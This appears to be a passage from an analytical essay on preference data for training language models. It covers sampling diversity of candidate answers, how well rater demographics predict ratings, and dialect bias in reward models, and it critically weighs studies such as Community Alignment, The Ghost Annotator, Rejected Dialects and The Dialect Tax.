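Raters cannot show a preference for a kind of answer they never see. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the variety in people's preferences models' answers cover. They asked 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, to choose between prepared answers to everyday requests such as travel recommendations. The answers varied along two dimensions that researchers often use to compare societies. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from an emphasis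 on economic and physical security to an emphasis on individual autonomy.

In all five countries, people's choices varied widely on both dimensions. The researchers then had 21 language models write their own answers to the same requests. Almost all the answers in English leaned towards secular values and individual autonomy, and only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range.

Developers usually draw each candidate answer independently, so a rare kind of answer seldom reaches the raters. If a model gave a traditional answer 4% of the time on every prompt, the chance of at least one in a set of four would be

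$$1 - 0.96^4 \approx 15\%$$

which is the average that Zhang and colleagues found. Independent sampling would need about 22 answers per prompt to reach the 60% that they achieved by asking one model for four diverse answers. They call their method negatively correlated sampling, because each answer in a set makes similar ones less likely.

To see whether this helped models learn, the researchers took prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidate answers: one from a single model, one with PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and one from a single model asked to give varied answers. GPT-4o then picked whichever answer better reflected a chosen value, such as tradition. Models fine-tuned on either of the first two sets reflected that value better than the original model only about half the time, the rate expected by chance. Models fine-tuned on the varied answers did so about 70%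 to 90% of the time.

This experiment varied the answers but used the same automatic judge for every choice, so the results show that similar answers can hide even a perfectly consistent preference. They do not show how much a model would change if more varied people made the choices. The same judge also graded the finished models, so a model could score well by learning the judge's particular idea of a traditional answer. On PRISM comparisons that people had labelled, the judge was right 86% of the time on the traditional–secular dimension and 78% on the other.

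Zhang and colleagues used their sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, while PRISM has only one rater per prompt. If two PRISM raters make different choices, they may have different values or may have seen different answers. Researchers could use Community Alignment to train the same model on different groups' choices between the same varied answers. That would be a stronger test than either experiment here.

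### How much a rater's group predicts

Recruiting by demographic group changes the training data only as far as the groups rate differently, and a real difference between groups can still be a small one. Suppose that men rate answers 0.3 points less toxic than women on a five-point scale, while ratings within each sex have a standard deviation of 1.2. With equal numbers of men and women, sex accounts for

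$$\frac{0.15^2}{0.15^2 + 1.2^2} \approx 1.5\%$$

of the variation in ratings. Raising the share of women in the pool from 20% to 50% would move the average rating by only 0.09 points.

People within a group can differ a lot in their ratings. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement within each of their six groups was between 0.33 and 0.44, so knowing how some women rated an answer would not help much in predicting another woman's rating.

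The trait that matters most also depends on what people are rating. Xu and colleagues found that age was the strongest demographic predictor of ratings for toxic comments, offensive comments and doctor–patient conversations, while race was the strongest for politeness and chatbot safety. A developer who balances a pool by one trait may therefore miss the one that matters. Xu and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues in which demographic information did not help a language model predict individual ratings. On the doctor–patient conversations, such a model did worse than a simple method that used only each rater's past ratings, which suggests that people's individual habits can matter more than their group.

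The largest differences in another study were also small. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) had 550 raters judge 2,262 everyday dilemmas, with ten raters for each. In one dilemma, a manager who fears layoffs must decide whether to admit this to an anxious team. Each dilemma offered one action that expressed a trait, such as empathy, and one that did not. The table shows how often raters chose the action that expressed the trait.

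| Trait | Women | Men | England | United States | Aged 18–34 | Aged 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 49% | 49% | 49% | 49% | 51% | 48% |
| Emotion regulation | 47% | 48% | 50% | 46% | 48% | 51% |
| Empathy | 41% | 43% | 42% | 42% | 47% | 42% |
| Impulsiveness | 42% | 42% | 43% | 41% | 43% | 41% |

These are averages over hundreds of dilemmas, so we can't tell from them whether the groups agreed about any particular one. Two groups could choose opposite actions every time and still both average 50%. Most of the raters were from the United States and the United Kingdom, and the comparison did not cover race or politics, where Ali and colleagues found differences.

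Taubenfeld and colleagues found that people's choices varied much more than models' choices. When raters split about evenly, a model asked repeatedly recommended the same action more than 90% of the time on average. Ten models from different families agreed with one another at least 83% of the time. The researchers had told the models to commit to one action, which ruled out hedging but did not require different models to choose the same action. Recruiting raters equally from every group would not necessarily restore this variety, since strong training on a single reward can turn a narrow majority into a nearly constant answer.

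A study of content moderation points the other way. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) tested whether four small language models judged harmful comments more like some people than others. They scored each human rating by how unexpected it was given the model's probabilities, and summarised each rater by the spread of these scores. They summarised each model by the cases in which its label matched no rater's. They then calculated what share of each demographic group fell among the quarter of raters closest to the model. If group made no difference, this share would be about 25% for every group.

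When Lai and colleagues built the models' profiles from three other datasets, the figure was always lowest for men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, at 21% to 22%, and highest for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania, at 28% to 29%. The researchers stress that this held for all four models, but every comparison used the same human raters, so the repeated result is weaker evidence than it seems. The lowest group had 169 men, so chance alone would typically move its figure by about three points. Lai and colleagues report that randomised similarity scores gave significantly different results, which is some evidence against chance.

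The pattern was less stable when the profiles were based on the comments these raters had judged. The figure for the young African men was then 13% with the smallest Llama model, which is hard to attribute to chance, but 27% with a larger one. Models may well be closer to some groups than to others, but which group they are furthest from can depend on the model.

The young African men were the largest group in the rater pool, so Lai and colleagues conclude that adding more raters from a group is not enough to align a model with it. Their experiment cannot support this conclusion. They did not train the models on these ratings, so the number of African men who judged the test comments could not have affected the models.

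### Dialect

Dialect lets researchers change the wording of a request while keeping its meaning the same. Hofmann and colleagues drew attention to the subject in 2024 with *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) write in *Rejected Dialects* that this work suggests alignment training can hide racial biases from pretraining without removing them.

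Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 examples from a standard benchmark, each with a request, a better answer and a worse one. A program rewrote the examples in African American Language, the researchers' preferred name for African American Vernacular English, using rules that speakers had checked. All 17 models picked the better answer less often after the rewriting. The drop averaged four percentage points, was seven at most, and was statistically significant for 12 models.

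Some of the mistakes were serious. One model gave its higher score to a refusal when the request was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but to an answer that revealed the number when the request was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" The right choice does not depend on the dialect, so these are errors of fact or safety rather than differences in taste.

The rewritten text may account for some of the loss. In an earlier test of the pronunciation rules on social media posts, dialect speakers rated the results only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, and the program sometimes produced odd spellings such as "uploat" for "upload". A related test checked whether reward models score the dialect version of a text lower. All 17 did with the program's text, but with 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six scored the dialect version lower, nine scored it higher, and two showed no significant difference.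 The comparison using people's texts is limited too, because most of them were tweets and none came with a request to answer.

When the request was in African American Language, all 17 models scored replies in mainstream English higher than replies in African American Language. This may not be a mistake. Mire and colleagues cite a study by Finch and colleagues in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Adding more raters who speak the dialect might therefore not change this preference.

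Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in the datasets used to train reward models, and they suggest that this partly explains the lower accuracy. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training models on better data.

A newer study, *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026), found no consistent penalty. The study gave ten reward models 1,200 reasoning problems in both standard English and the dialect, each with its correct answer. Elle subtracted the answer's score after the dialect question from its score after the standard one, so a positive number means that the same correct answer scored higher when the question was in standard English.

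| Task | Average gap across ten reward models |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

The gap in mathematics was not significant, and the other gaps were small compared with the spread of the scores. Five models had a significant gap in favour of standard English, three had one in favour of the dialect, and two had no significant gap.

Elle concludes from two reward models by the research institute Ai2 that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, reversed the bias. The model built on the basic version of an eight-billion-parameter Llama had a gap of +0.41, and the one built on the instruction-tuned version had a gap of −0.19. Each model has its own scale, so the raw gaps are not directly comparable. Relative to how much the gap varied between problems, they were about equal in size, at 0.35 and 0.31 standard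 deviations. A third Ai2 model, built on a larger instruction-tuned Llama, had a gap of only +0.03, so instruction tuning does not reliably produce a preference for the dialect.

It is also unclear whether these gaps would affect a chatbot. Training compares answers to the same question, so adding 0.41 to the score of every answer to a standard-English question would change nothing. The gap would matter if dialect lowered the scores of good answers more than those of bad ones, but Elle scored only correct answers. Mire and colleagues' accuracy test is more informative because it compared a better answer with a worse one.

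Part of the problem arises before any rater is involved. Elle found that, before post-training, nine language models gave the next piece of a dialect text, on average, about 57% of the probability they gave the next piece of the standard version. Eight finished models, including two versions of GPT-5.5, also solved fewer problems in the dialect, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points when they reasoned step by step. Elle did not train any models, so it cannot show how much each stage of training contributes to these gaps.

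Raters who speak the dialect could correct a reward model that mistakes a harmless phrase for an insult or misses a dangerous request. They might help less if a chatbot was trained on too little of the dialect to follow a problem written in it. The chatbot would probably need more text in the dialect, which raters don't supply if they only choose between answers in standard English. Similarly, people who had more contact with another race in adulthood tended to have better attitudes towards it, but were no better at recognising its faces.
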